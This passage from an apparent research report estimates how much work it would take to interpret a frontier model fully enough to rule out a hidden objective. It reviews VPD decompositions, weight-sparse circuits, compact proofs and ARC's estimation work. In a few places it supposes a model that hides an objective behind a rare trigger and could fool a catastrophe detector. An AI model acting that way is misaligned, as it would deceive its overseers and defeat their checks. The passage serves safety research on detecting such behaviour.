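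Researchers could also use the test to build an explanation of the whole model from explanations of single inputs, first combining them into explanations of tasks. If one set of subcomponents is enough to explain the output on one input and another set is enough for a second input, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. This isn't guaranteed for attribution graphs made with transcoders.

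The result is much smaller than the list of virtual weights for the one-layer model. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, but the model used only about 10,000, averaging 205 per token. Each subcomponent consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so the 10,000 contain between 15 and 38 million numbers in total. Together they describe about 28 million weights. The account is therefore about as large as the part of the model it covers, rather than 100 times larger.

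The number of subcomponents in use also seems to depend more on the model than on the researchers' choices. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available by a factor of eight, the number in use (under a slightly different definition of use) stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of transcoder features in use, however, grew almost in proportion to the number available. If the subcomponent result holds for larger models, *n* would no longer be an arbitrary choice in estimates of the whole-model total.

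VPD also makes attention easier to study. In one layer, the queries use 15 of VPD's subcomponents and the keys use 48. Queries and keys are the two inputs that determine where a head attends. These subcomponents form 720 query-key pairs, few enough for the researchers to plot them all for every head. One pair makes several heads attend to recent tokens, a behaviour that researchers usually attribute to a single head.

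The decomposition is only moderately accurate, though. The original model has a loss of 2.71. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents with an importance above zero, the loss was 2.94, a loss the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. A more serious weakness is that some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts can change the output completely. In the search for damaging combinations, they measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of output probabilities are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness researchers need before they can safely combine explanations, but they argue that perfect robustness is too strict a requirement because a search can always exploit interference.

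In their study of bracket closing, for text that begins "< u , v", one version of the method explains the model's prediction of ">" with a graph of 14 subcomponents. This graph gives the right answer if all the other subcomponents are removed, but fails completely if the search selects which of them to leave in. A graph built to withstand the search has 162 subcomponents, though it explains a different prediction, the model's prediction of ">" right after "u".

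Much of the model is still undescribed. The decomposition leaves out the tables that convert tokens to activations and back, which contain more than half of the model's 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues analysed only a few behaviours in detail. Their graphs show which subcomponents influence which others, but nobody could calculate the output from a graph without running the model, because the graphs do not show how subcomponents combine inside the neurons. Turner and colleagues say that connections between subcomponents will contain interference too.

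The practical benefits are also unproven. Bushnaq and colleagues edited one subcomponent by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects, even though the researchers had chosen the task because it suited their own method.

APD needs a copy of the entire parameter list for each component, which splitting single matrices avoids. Bushnaq and colleagues still list better compute efficiency among the improvements they want before scaling up. They suggest that decomposing a model for one narrow set of inputs might take substantially less compute, but this would no longer explain the whole model.

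A rarely triggered objective poses a different problem for VPD than for a transcoder. VPD's subcomponents and remainder must add up to the original weights, so the decomposition can't leave the objective out. But if the trigger never occurs in the data, nothing in the training favors giving the objective its own subcomponent. It could end up in the remainder or be spread across subcomponents with other labels.

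### Training models with mostly zero weights

Another way to reduce the number of connections is to train a model with few of them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. An informal comparison, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes this as a straightforward way to ensure that a model has no interference weights, but a terribly inefficient way to train one.

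Gao and colleagues tested their models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it, with everything else fixed at its average activity. These parts, called circuits, had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits from ordinary models with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string.

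A circuit like this covers a whole task, so it is more general than an attribution graph. Gao's summary of the work (leogao, 2025) calls the circuits "global rather than datapoint dependent", but they are global only within a task that the researchers chose beforehand. The main parts of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and closing strings uses nine of them. In a circuit that counts brackets, the main parts have 283 such connections, and parts that the simplified description omits have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think the bracket circuit would be difficult to find without data from the task.

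They took about one researcher-day to explain each of three circuits, which they had picked because they looked simple. One resulting explanation predicts mistakes. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model does make this mistake, as do ordinary models of similar ability. A safety investigator would want a whole-model account to predict failures on new inputs in this way.

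Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to describe single weights without choosing a task. Their pipeline removes one weight and records where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". To score a rule, the pipeline restores the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it does not. A good rule recovers most of the lost performance in the first case and little in the second, and it must also work on new text.

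| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues, trained on code | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on short stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on short stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim call these figures a lower bound, since their rules cannot easily express meaning or refer to distant text. The rules also predict when a weight matters but don't describe what it calculates. Writing 100 rules for each weight would mean generating millions of rules, even for a small sparse model with tens of thousands of nonzero weights.

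The small circuits may also misrepresent how the model works. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the main results of Gao and colleagues and found evidence that the circuits can differ from the model's true computations. This is possible because the search selects for small circuits that get the right answers, so it can find parts that solve the task on their own in a way the full model does not. Gao and colleagues did show that the model performs much worse on a task without its circuit, which proves the parts matter, but they might play a different role in the full model. Gao and colleagues also say that fixing the other parts at their averages is an imperfect test. A low connection count is therefore not enough to show that the model has been explained correctly and with little effort.

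Sparse training is impractical for frontier models because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They conclude that their method can't fully explain a frontier model.

They suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. In early tests on a four-layer model, they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string, and the translated change made the ordinary model more likely to close the string with the other mark. For a frontier model, they propose doing this only for a narrow range of inputs, such as those involving deception. That would take much less compute, but developers would need to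 know which inputs to include, and they don't know this for a hidden objective with an unknown trigger.

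## Small models where both costs can be calculated

Researchers can calculate how much work it takes to explain a whole model when the model is a tiny network that does one simple task. They can only estimate this for useful language models, because nobody has yet produced a whole-model account of one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated the work for networks that pick the largest number in a list. They compared two ways to guarantee a network's accuracy: running it on every possible list, and proving from its weights that it must be right on most of them.

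### Finding the largest number

The networks are transformers with one layer, one attention head and no MLP layer. Each receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should return the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, few enough to test them all. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

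All the networks work in much the same way. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the answer. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's share of attention by about 3.4, so 50 gets about 230,000 times as much as 40. Close numbers are harder to tell apart. In the list 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets just over half of the attention.

A proof in this setting consists of a calculation on the weights that produces a number and a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the number cannot exceed the true accuracy. Researchers need to make the argument only once, so the length of a proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

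The longest proof runs the network on every list. A much shorter one relies on the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For example, if the network is right about 7, 7, 50, 12, about 23, 23, 50, 12, and about a few similar lists, it must also be right about 7, 23, 50, 12, roughly because the scores for that list are a mixture of the scores for the others. The proof therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (where the network gives its answer) and one other. The number of these cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

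Sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every one of these cases. They group the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for the whole group. Some also replace the full matrix of attention scores with its main pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. The table shows averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
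|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder treatment of errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than trying every list, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Reducing the work by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by 25 percentage points. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found a clear trade-off between the length of a proof and how much it guarantees.

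They also measured how much each proof leaves unexplained by counting the values someone would still have to look up after accepting the explanation. Trying every list leaves about a billion values, one score for each of the 64 possible answers to each list. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000 and the sub-cubic proof about 8,000. Shorter proofs therefore use more understanding of the network, but their guarantees are weaker because the explanation simplifies what the network does. Among proofs of the same type that relied on the main attention pattern, the guarantee was usually better for networks where that pattern was more dominant.

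Arguing from the weights becomes more worthwhile as lists get longer.

| Numbers in list | Possible lists | Operations to try every list | Operations for cubic proof | Accuracy guaranteed by cubic proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.8 million | 10^14 | 34 million | 95.3% |
| 5 | 1.1 billion | 2 × 10^16 | 70 million | 94.1% |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 8 × 10^25 | 270 million | 91.4% |
| 20 | 1.3 × 10^36 | 4 × 10^44 | 540 million | 88.4% |

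For lists of 20, trying every input would take about 10^21 times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. The cubic proof takes under two minutes. These figures exclude the time researchers spent understanding the networks and devising the arguments, although they could reuse that work on all 151 networks and on 604 others.

The 95.3% guarantee leaves 4.7% of lists uncovered, and the network is right about nearly all of them. By the 3/N rule, about 64 correct answers in a row on random lists would support the same bound with 95% confidence. Unlike such a sample, the proof is certain and shows which lists it covers. With four numbers, someone could complete the guarantee by running the network on the remaining 790,000 or so lists, which is about a twentieth of the work of checking every list. With 20 numbers, about 1.5 × 10^35 lists remain, and a network could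 behave differently on any of them without contradicting the proof.

### Why small errors add up

Most of the lost accuracy comes from parts of the network that the explanation treats as noise. Their effects are usually small, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine.

Suppose the score for the right answer is the sum of two parts. On some inputs the parts contribute 10 and 0, and on the rest 0 and 10, so the total is always 10. Calculating the minimum of each part separately gives 0 for both, which guarantees only a total of 0. The solution is to account in one place for the property of the input that both parts depend on. Gross and colleagues used a version of this idea to raise the sub-cubic guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations. In another sub-cubic proof, a better way of bounding the leftover errors raised the guarantee from almost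 zero to 63.3%.

These improvements need known structure in the errors, which is often missing. For example, the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Replacing the final product with its main pattern causes only a small error. Replacing each matrix with its main pattern before multiplying would take less computation, but the worst-case error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guarantees nothing useful. The researchers knew of no way to show that the errors stay small without multiplying out the full matrices, which is the computation they were trying to avoid.

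This could get worse in larger models. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, they typically add up to about 10, but in the worst case they add up to 100. For a million errors, the typical total is about 1,000 and the worst case is a million. Interference weights could produce very many such errors. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation, at least for people, of why such errors don't build up across layers.

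### Modular addition, explained several times

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so with a modulus of 113, 100 + 50 = 37. It became a standard test case after Nanda, Chan and colleagues said in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm that small transformers learn for it. Their main network has one layer and only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs.

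The network turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds the angles. It then scores every possible answer *c* to the sum of *a* and *b*:

score(c) = Σ α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c)), where w_k = 2πk/113

The numbers α_k set the weight of each term. Every cosine is largest when *c* is the right answer, but a single cosine gives some wrong answers nearly the same score. The network adds five cosines with different frequencies, so that they reinforce each other at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

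The evidence for this was strong. The formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing those scores with the formula's slightly improved the predictions. The network performed no better than chance without the five frequencies, but removing all the others did not worsen its performance.

Even so, part of the network remained a black box. Nanda and colleagues had described what goes into the MLP layer and what comes out, but not how the layer turns one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked this out for a related network with a modulus of 59 and 512 neurons. Its attention is fixed, so it starts by averaging the two inputs, and the MLP layer has to double the angle of the result. Each neuron contributes something like a thin rectangle under a curve, and adding up the rectangles approximates an integral:

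∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π

Yip and colleagues tested the explanation by using it to calculate a limit on the approximation error without trying every input. For the network's four main frequencies, the limit was between 48% and 70% of the size of the integral. The actual error, which they measured by trying every input, was 3% to 5%. Any limit below 100% shows that the explanation captures something real. This one is more than ten times too loose because the calculation assumes that the curve is as steep as possible everywhere and doesn't account for rectangles that are too large offsetting ones that are too small.

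The closer look also corrected an earlier account. Researchers had thought that these networks used a "pizza" algorithm, with scores of the form

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is near zero when *a* and *b* are about half a turn apart on the circle, so the pizza formula predicts that the network will do poorly on those pairs. But the formula explained only 86% of the variation in the scores, while the same formula without the first factor explained 98%. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, which adds a term that favours the right answer where the pizza algorithm fails. Dismissing the weaker responses as noise would therefore lead to wrong predictions about which inputs the network does poorly on.

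The explanation does not fit every network equally well. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks that differed only in their random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output, as the explanation requires. In another 27, fewer than ten neurons had frequencies that didn't match. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that other training settings can produce different circuits, and looks for one abstract algorithm behind them. Researchers were still studying exactly how a trained two-layer network uses these frequencies three years after the first claim of a full explanation, when *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offered what it calls a comprehensive answer.

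### Estimating instead of proving

Gross and colleagues suggest that accepting an estimate that is usually right, instead of demanding a proof, might avoid the build-up of errors. The Alignment Research Center has taken this approach. It tries to estimate a network's average output from the weights, and judges the estimate by whether it is at least as accurate as averaging the network's outputs on random inputs with the same amount of compute.

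This approach's clearest success is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied MLPs with random weights. Their method starts from the known distribution of inputs and calculates the approximate distribution of the activations layer by layer, without running the network on any input. The simplest version tracks little more than averages. More accurate versions add the correlations between neurons, and then further statistics, called cumulants, that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

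For a network of width *n* and fixed depth, the time needed to reach a typical error of ε grows as follows:

sampling: n²/ε²

best method from the weights: n/ε²

The advantage therefore grows with width, but the proof covers only certain activation functions and small ε. In experiments with four hidden layers of width 256, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

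The method does even better on rare outputs, where sampling is weakest. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with about as much compute as sampling needs for *N* inputs, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/*N* to within 30%. According to the same post, the method often takes longer to run than sampling because the researchers have not optimised it for real hardware. AIcrowd, which organised a contest on the problem with the centre, says the method breaks down as networks get deeper.

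Training creates the larger difficulty. In a random network, the activations stay close to a bell curve, so a few statistics describe them well. Training can make specific, more complicated patterns important, and the method would need information about which ones to track. The Alignment Research Center hopes to supply this information as "advice" and update it at each training step. The center's *Competing with sampling* reports substantial progress on two-layer networks by late 2025, but only with a very wide hidden layer and training confined to the second layer.

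### A trained network with 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* shows how quickly trained networks become hard to explain. It is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. The centre has spent the most time on recurrent networks, which read a list one number at a time and then give the position of the second-largest number.

| Parameters | Numbers in list | Accuracy | Result |
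|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not understood |

In the smallest network, the difference between the two answers' scores follows one of six simple formulas, depending on the inputs. Four of the formulas always give the right answer. The other two are wrong only when the inputs are almost equal, so the calculated error rate is about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating that rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of inputs.

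The centre has a demanding definition of full understanding, based on how many bits of "surprise" an explanation contains. A yes-or-no fact that was equally likely to go either way adds one bit. An explanation is complete if the total surprise, including anything still unexplained about the accuracy, is no greater than the amount of selection that went into training. The explanation of the ten-parameter network has about 40 bits, which the researchers think is plausibly low enough. Checking each formula separately would not meet this standard in a much deeper network, because the number of formulas grows exponentially with depth.

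The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, and the researchers worked out roughly what five of them do. For example, one tracks the largest number before the most recent one, and others track the largest number with one of the recent entries left out. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate, better than the trained one. But they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their own design, so the design did not explain how the trained network solves the task.

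They also could not estimate its accuracy from the weights as efficiently as by sampling. The Alignment Research Center says that doing so would be a major research breakthrough, and has set it as a public challenge. The center has beaten sampling on random networks with about 330,000 weights, over 700 times as many as this model. The number of weights alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain, so estimates for frontier models that only scale up the effort per parameter are unreliable.

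### Defining the thing to rule out

These results support the case for whole-model accounts. Increasing the list length from 4 to 20 multiplies the work of trying every input by about 10^30, but the work of the cubic proof by only about 16. However, this difference comes from longer inputs to a network of about the same size. Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether their approach can scale to larger models, and say the answer depends largely on whether interpretability can.

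A program can also check whether an answer is the largest number in a list or the sum of two numbers. A proof about performance needs a scoring rule of this kind. Wu and colleagues list board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as other settings where researchers could specify both the inputs and the score. Nobody has a comparable rule for determining from a language model's answer whether a hidden objective produced it. An honest model could give the same answer as one that is waiting for a better opportunity to pursue a hidden objective.

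One possible substitute is a "catastrophe detector", a system of AI models that investigates an output and labels it catastrophic or safe. Researchers could then estimate how often the model under study produces catastrophic outputs. The Alignment Research Center notes that a model smarter than the detector could fool it, and hopes to address this separately. Even a perfect detector would reveal only objectives that lead to outputs it labels catastrophic.

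The centre thinks a program would use the explanations behind such estimates to calculate the probability of a catastrophe. It does not expect people to read them, because they could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. It conjectures that finding the explanation during training would take about as much compute as the training itself. If so, explaining a whole model would take a lot of compute but few expert hours per model, though nobody has shown this for a realistic trained network.

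An example from *Competing with sampling* shows how much such an estimate depends on the explanation. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each of which is true on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^-18, and about 3 million samples are enough to estimate it, while direct sampling would need about 10^18. But suppose a hidden objective makes all three conditions true together on one input in a billion. An estimate that assumed independence would be a billion times too low, and the 3 million samples would have about a 0.3% chance of including an input that reveals the mistake.

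## Extending both estimates to a frontier model

Nobody seems to have published an estimate in 2025 or 2026 of how many person-years it would take to explain a frontier model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls fine-grained analysis of the largest models "computationally expensive and sometimes intractable" but gives no figure. Anyone who needs one has to extrapolate from smaller studies and fill the gaps with assumptions.

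| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Working year | 2,000 hours | Convention |
| Time to explain one output token | 2 hours | Upper end of Lindsey and colleagues' figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Number of features | 30 million | Largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Number of features, high case | 1 billion | Low end of the "billions" that Olah and colleagues worry they will need |
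| Time to describe one feature | 5 minutes | Assumed |
| Connections kept per feature | 100 | Assumed |
| Time to check one connection | 1 minute | Assumed |

The three assumed values are guesses, and readers can substitute their own. The values from Claude 3.5 Haiku are probably too low for a frontier model of late 2026, which is likely to need more features and produce much longer outputs. Both totals leave out training the transcoder, because both kinds of work need one and training one mostly takes compute.

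### The two totals

If explaining the model's output on one input takes two hours, one person can explain 1,000 outputs in a year, so a million inputs take 1,000 person-years. If none of the million explanations finds a hidden objective, the 3/N rule gives an upper bound of three in a million on how often one is active. Lowering the bound to one in a billion takes 3 billion inputs, or 3 million person-years, even if an explanation never misses an active objective.

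For the whole model, a working year has 120,000 minutes, and each feature takes 5 minutes to describe plus 100 minutes for its connections:

person-years = n × (5 + 100) / 120,000

| Work | Number of items | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Explain 1 million outputs | 1 million | 1,000 |
| Explain enough outputs for a bound of one in a billion | 3 billion | 3 million |
| Describe 30 million features | 30 million | 1,250 |
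| Check 100 connections for each of them | 3 billion | 25,000 |
| Describe 1 billion features | 1 billion | 42,000 |
| Check 100 connections for each of them | 100 billion | 830,000 |
| Check every pair among 30 million features | 450 trillion | 3.8 billion |
| Check every pair among 1 billion features | 5 × 10^17 | 4.2 trillion |

A full grid pairing 30 million features with each other has 9 × 10^14 entries, and one for a billion features has 10^18. The counts in the table are about half as large because features can influence only those in later layers. Checking every remaining pair among 30 million features would still occupy nearly half the world's population for a year. A whole-model account is therefore conceivable only if researchers can discard almost all the connections before anyone looks at them.

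With that filter, reverse-engineering the whole model would take about 26,000 person-years for 30 million features and 875,000 for a billion. A team of 1,000 people would need 26 years for the smaller job, and the model would be out of use long before they finished.

### The break-even number of inputs

The two approaches take the same number of hours when N·c = n·d + m·k, so the break-even number of inputs is

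N = (n·d + m·k) / c

For 30 million features, this is 30 million × 105 minutes / 120 minutes, or about 26 million inputs. For a billion features, it is 875 million. Both figures are close to the number of features because, under these assumptions, describing a feature with its connections takes about as long as explaining one output.

A developer can also express the break-even point as a bound on how often the objective is active. If none of 26 million explanations shows the objective, it is active on at most about one input in 9 million. Sampling takes less work if a weaker bound is enough. For a bound of one in a billion, the whole-model account takes less work in theory, by a factor of more than 100 with 30 million features and about 3.4 with a billion features.

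The calculation compares only hours, so the two products are not interchangeable even at the break-even point. It also assumes that every explanation takes as long as the first, which can't be quite right. If each graph has 50 features to label, 600,000 graphs contain 30 million labels, as many as the transcoder has features. Long before the break-even point, researchers would mostly encounter features they had already labelled. Suppose labelling takes one of the two hours at first and eventually takes no time, while grouping and testing still take the other hour. The break-even point then rises to about 52 million explanations, but establishing the bound of one in a billion still takes 1.5 million person-years.

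### Coverage, output length and missed objectives

The per-input total is a product, so the effects of changing its assumptions multiply. The table starts from the estimate of 1,000 person-years for a million inputs and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Multiplies the total by | New total, in person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Spend four hours per output, to allow for testing | 2 | 2,000 |
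| Keep the same bound when an explanation reveals an active objective only a quarter of the time | 4 | 4,000 |
| Explain all 200 tokens of each answer | 200 | 200,000 |
| Lower the bound to one in a billion | 3,000 | 3 million |

Together, the four changes bring the total to 4.8 billion person-years. The factor of 4 for missed objectives already accounts for failed attempts, so applying the success rate as well would count them twice.

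The required bound matters most, and the developer chooses it. Checking whether an objective is active in more than one conversation in a thousand takes 3,000 inputs, or three person-years of work, which a small team could finish in a few months. The work becomes infeasible when the developer demands near certainty about rare behaviour.

Output length is more of a technical problem. Explaining every token of a 200-token answer takes 400 hours, which lowers the break-even number from 26 million inputs to about 130,000. Tracing one graph per sentence instead of one per token would save much of that time.

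### Connections and the share of computation captured

Connections account for 95% of the hours in the whole-model total. Describing a feature in one minute instead of five would save only 1,000 of the 26,000 person-years. Keeping 10 connections per feature instead of 100 would reduce the total to 3,750 person-years.

Descriptions would add more to the estimate if they had to meet a higher standard. Five minutes is only long enough to read some examples of text and write a label. Searching for rare secondary meanings might require a full working day per feature, or 120,000 person-years for 30 million features.

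The best test of the assumed 100 connections is the one-layer model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Removing the least effective 85% of its 331 million virtual weights leaves 50 million, which would take about 410 person-years to check at one minute each.

Those 50 million weights connect 13,312 units: 4,096 input tokens, 1,024 positions, 4,096 features and 4,096 output tokens. That is an average of about 3,700 kept weights per unit, 37 times the assumed 100. At the same density, 30 million features would take more than 900,000 person-years. The density may well be lower in a large transcoder, because its features are narrower than most tokens and have fewer chances to interact. But nobody has measured it there, and the only existing measurement suggests that 100 is optimistic.

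The estimate depends to a similar degree on how much of the computation the account has to capture. In the one-layer model, checking the weights that provide 90% of the total helpfulness would take 67 person-years, checking those that provide 99% would take about 375, and checking all the weights that help on average would take about 1,300. Turner and colleagues find it difficult to say whether 90% or 99% is the better guide, particularly because removing many weights together can have effects that removing them one at a time doesn't predict. The higher figures are more relevant to a search for a hidden objective, which may depend on rarely used connections.

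Even after the full 26,000 person-years, researchers would have described only what the transcoder captures, which is roughly four fifths of the variation in the MLP outputs and none of the attention computation. If attention added connections in the same proportion as in the one-layer model, checking them all would take about 140,000 person-years instead of 25,000. The figure could be higher still, because large models have many more attention heads.

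A better basis could matter more than any of these adjustments. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model into about 10,000 subcomponents. At 105 minutes each, they would take about nine person-years, compared with 410 for the one-layer model, which has less than a twentieth as many parameters. Nobody has shown that 105 minutes would be enough for one of these subcomponents, and the decomposition was only moderately accurate. Still, the comparison suggests that a research group with a fixed budget should try to find better units before hiring people to label the current ones.

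### An estimate from 2020

An earlier attempt to estimate the effort of explaining a whole model comes from an online discussion about image classifiers. In *An analytic perspective on AI alignment*, Filan (2020) proposed that developers examine a system before deployment to determine whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try. He wanted "mechanistic" transparency, an understanding of how the system works inside. Rohin Shah, who published the *Alignment Newsletter*, replied in the comments that this seemed far too hard.

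Shah first suggested that an AI system its developers understood might cost 100 times as much as one they did not. When Filan questioned this, Shah said he had no basis for the number and that an estimate based on existing work would be much higher. Training a classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost about $50. Researchers had spent perhaps 10 person-years trying to understand one such classifier. At $250,000 per person-year, that work cost $2.5 million, or 50,000 times as much as the training.

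He also listed reasons why the ratio might be too high. The $50 excluded the researchers' time, the trial runs used to choose training settings, and data collection, which alone might reduce the ratio tenfold. Filan added that later projects should take less work because researchers had learned from the first what to look for. On the other hand, the 10 person-years had not produced a finished account. Shah thought the researchers were "maybe getting close" to a rough understanding.

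Training has since become much more expensive, which changes the ratio of interpretability cost to training cost more than anything researchers have learned about interpretability. At Shah's $250,000 per person-year, the 26,000 person-years for 30 million features would cost about $6.6 billion. That is 66 times the cost of training a $100 million model and about 7 times that of a $1 billion model. Both are far below the old ratio of 50,000, even though the work is about 2,600 times the 10 person-years Shah had in mind. Applying the old ratio to a $100 million model would give $5 trillion, so training cost is a poor basis for extrapolation.

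Shah expected the work of interpreting a system to grow at least in proportion to the system's complexity, and probably faster, because he doubted that people could easily divide a network into parts they could understand separately. Filan agreed that this was the difficulty and was working on ways to make networks more modular. In the whole-model formula, the question is whether *m*, the number of connections to check, grows in proportion to *n* or faster.

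### Replacing people with AI labour

Shah priced only human labour, but language models can now do some of the same work cheaply. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, label the features in graphs for Gemma 2 2B and sort them into groups. The model writes each label from five text passages and the output tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses. It then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges or drops groups. Annotating a heavily pruned graph costs about $0.05, and annotating one with 585 features costs about $0.60, compared with one to two hours of a researcher's time.

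The larger graph costs about a tenth of a cent per feature. The next table applies these prices to the earlier totals. It is based on the assumption, made without evidence, that checking a connection would cost the same as labelling a feature.

| Work | Number of items | Person-years | Cost with AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotate graphs for 1 million outputs | 1 million | 1,000 | $600,000 |
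| Annotate graphs for 3 billion outputs | 3 billion | 3 million | $1.8 billion |
| Label 30 million features | 30 million | 1,250 | $30,000 |
| Check 100 connections for each of them | 3 billion | 25,000 | $3 million |
| Check every pair among them | 450 trillion | 3.8 billion | $450 billion |

These prices leave out the compute for making the graphs and for testing the results by intervention. ADAG needed nine seconds of GPU time per graph on an 8-billion-parameter model, so 3 billion graphs would take 7.5 million GPU-hours at that rate. *Circuit Insights* reports that analysing what activates 1,000 features takes about 8 hours on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, and that the time grows with the number of features. Thirty million features would take 240,000 GPU-hours, and a billion would take 8 million. A frontier model would need more because each pass through it takes more computation,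 but a large developer could still afford most of this.

AI labour lowers the price of each item but does not change how many items there are. The number of inputs depends on the bound the developer wants, and the number of connections depends on the decomposition and the filter. The total in the last row is therefore still enormous at a tenth of a cent per pair, and with a billion features it would come to about $500 trillion. The break-even number of inputs also stays the same unless AI reduces the price of one kind of work by a larger factor than the other.

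People also have to read the graphs that the AI selects. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, had a stronger model rate how interesting each graph was, read the top 10 themselves, and found two interesting. In one, the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork" while features for rivers were active, which suggests that it was already preparing to name a river. If people read one graph in a hundred out of 3 billion, they would have 30 million to read, or 30,000 person-years of work. If they read fewer, they would rely more on the model that selects them, and people who read only the top 10 can't tell whether it was right to reject the other 990.

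### Checking the AI's work

The automatic groups were at least as good as human ones on the measures Patel and colleagues used. In one test, a language model received the description of a group and ten feature descriptions, and had to pick the one feature that belonged to the group. It succeeded 81% of the time for automatic groups of about the same size as the human ones, and 67% of the time for the human groups. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. On 100 two-step questions like the Dallas example, the pipeline found a group for the intermediate step in 97. In two of the other three, the right features were in the graph but the pipeline failed to group them.

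This error rate is low for research, but it was measured on a mechanism researchers already knew about. Overlooking 2% of the signs of a hidden objective would hardly change the bound. The greater risk is that an AI would overlook one particular kind of sign every time. On arithmetic prompts, the same pipeline gave labels too coarse to show the known structure, and running it on more sums would not have made them finer.

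Tests on well-known circuits may also overstate how well AI can do this work. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) warns that language models explaining such circuits may recall the published answer instead of working it out from experiments. The paper's system, which forms hypotheses about a circuit and tests them, produced useful explanations, though no underlying model was consistently best. A frontier model's hidden objective has no published answer to recall, so a developer needs results from circuits that the AI could not have read about.

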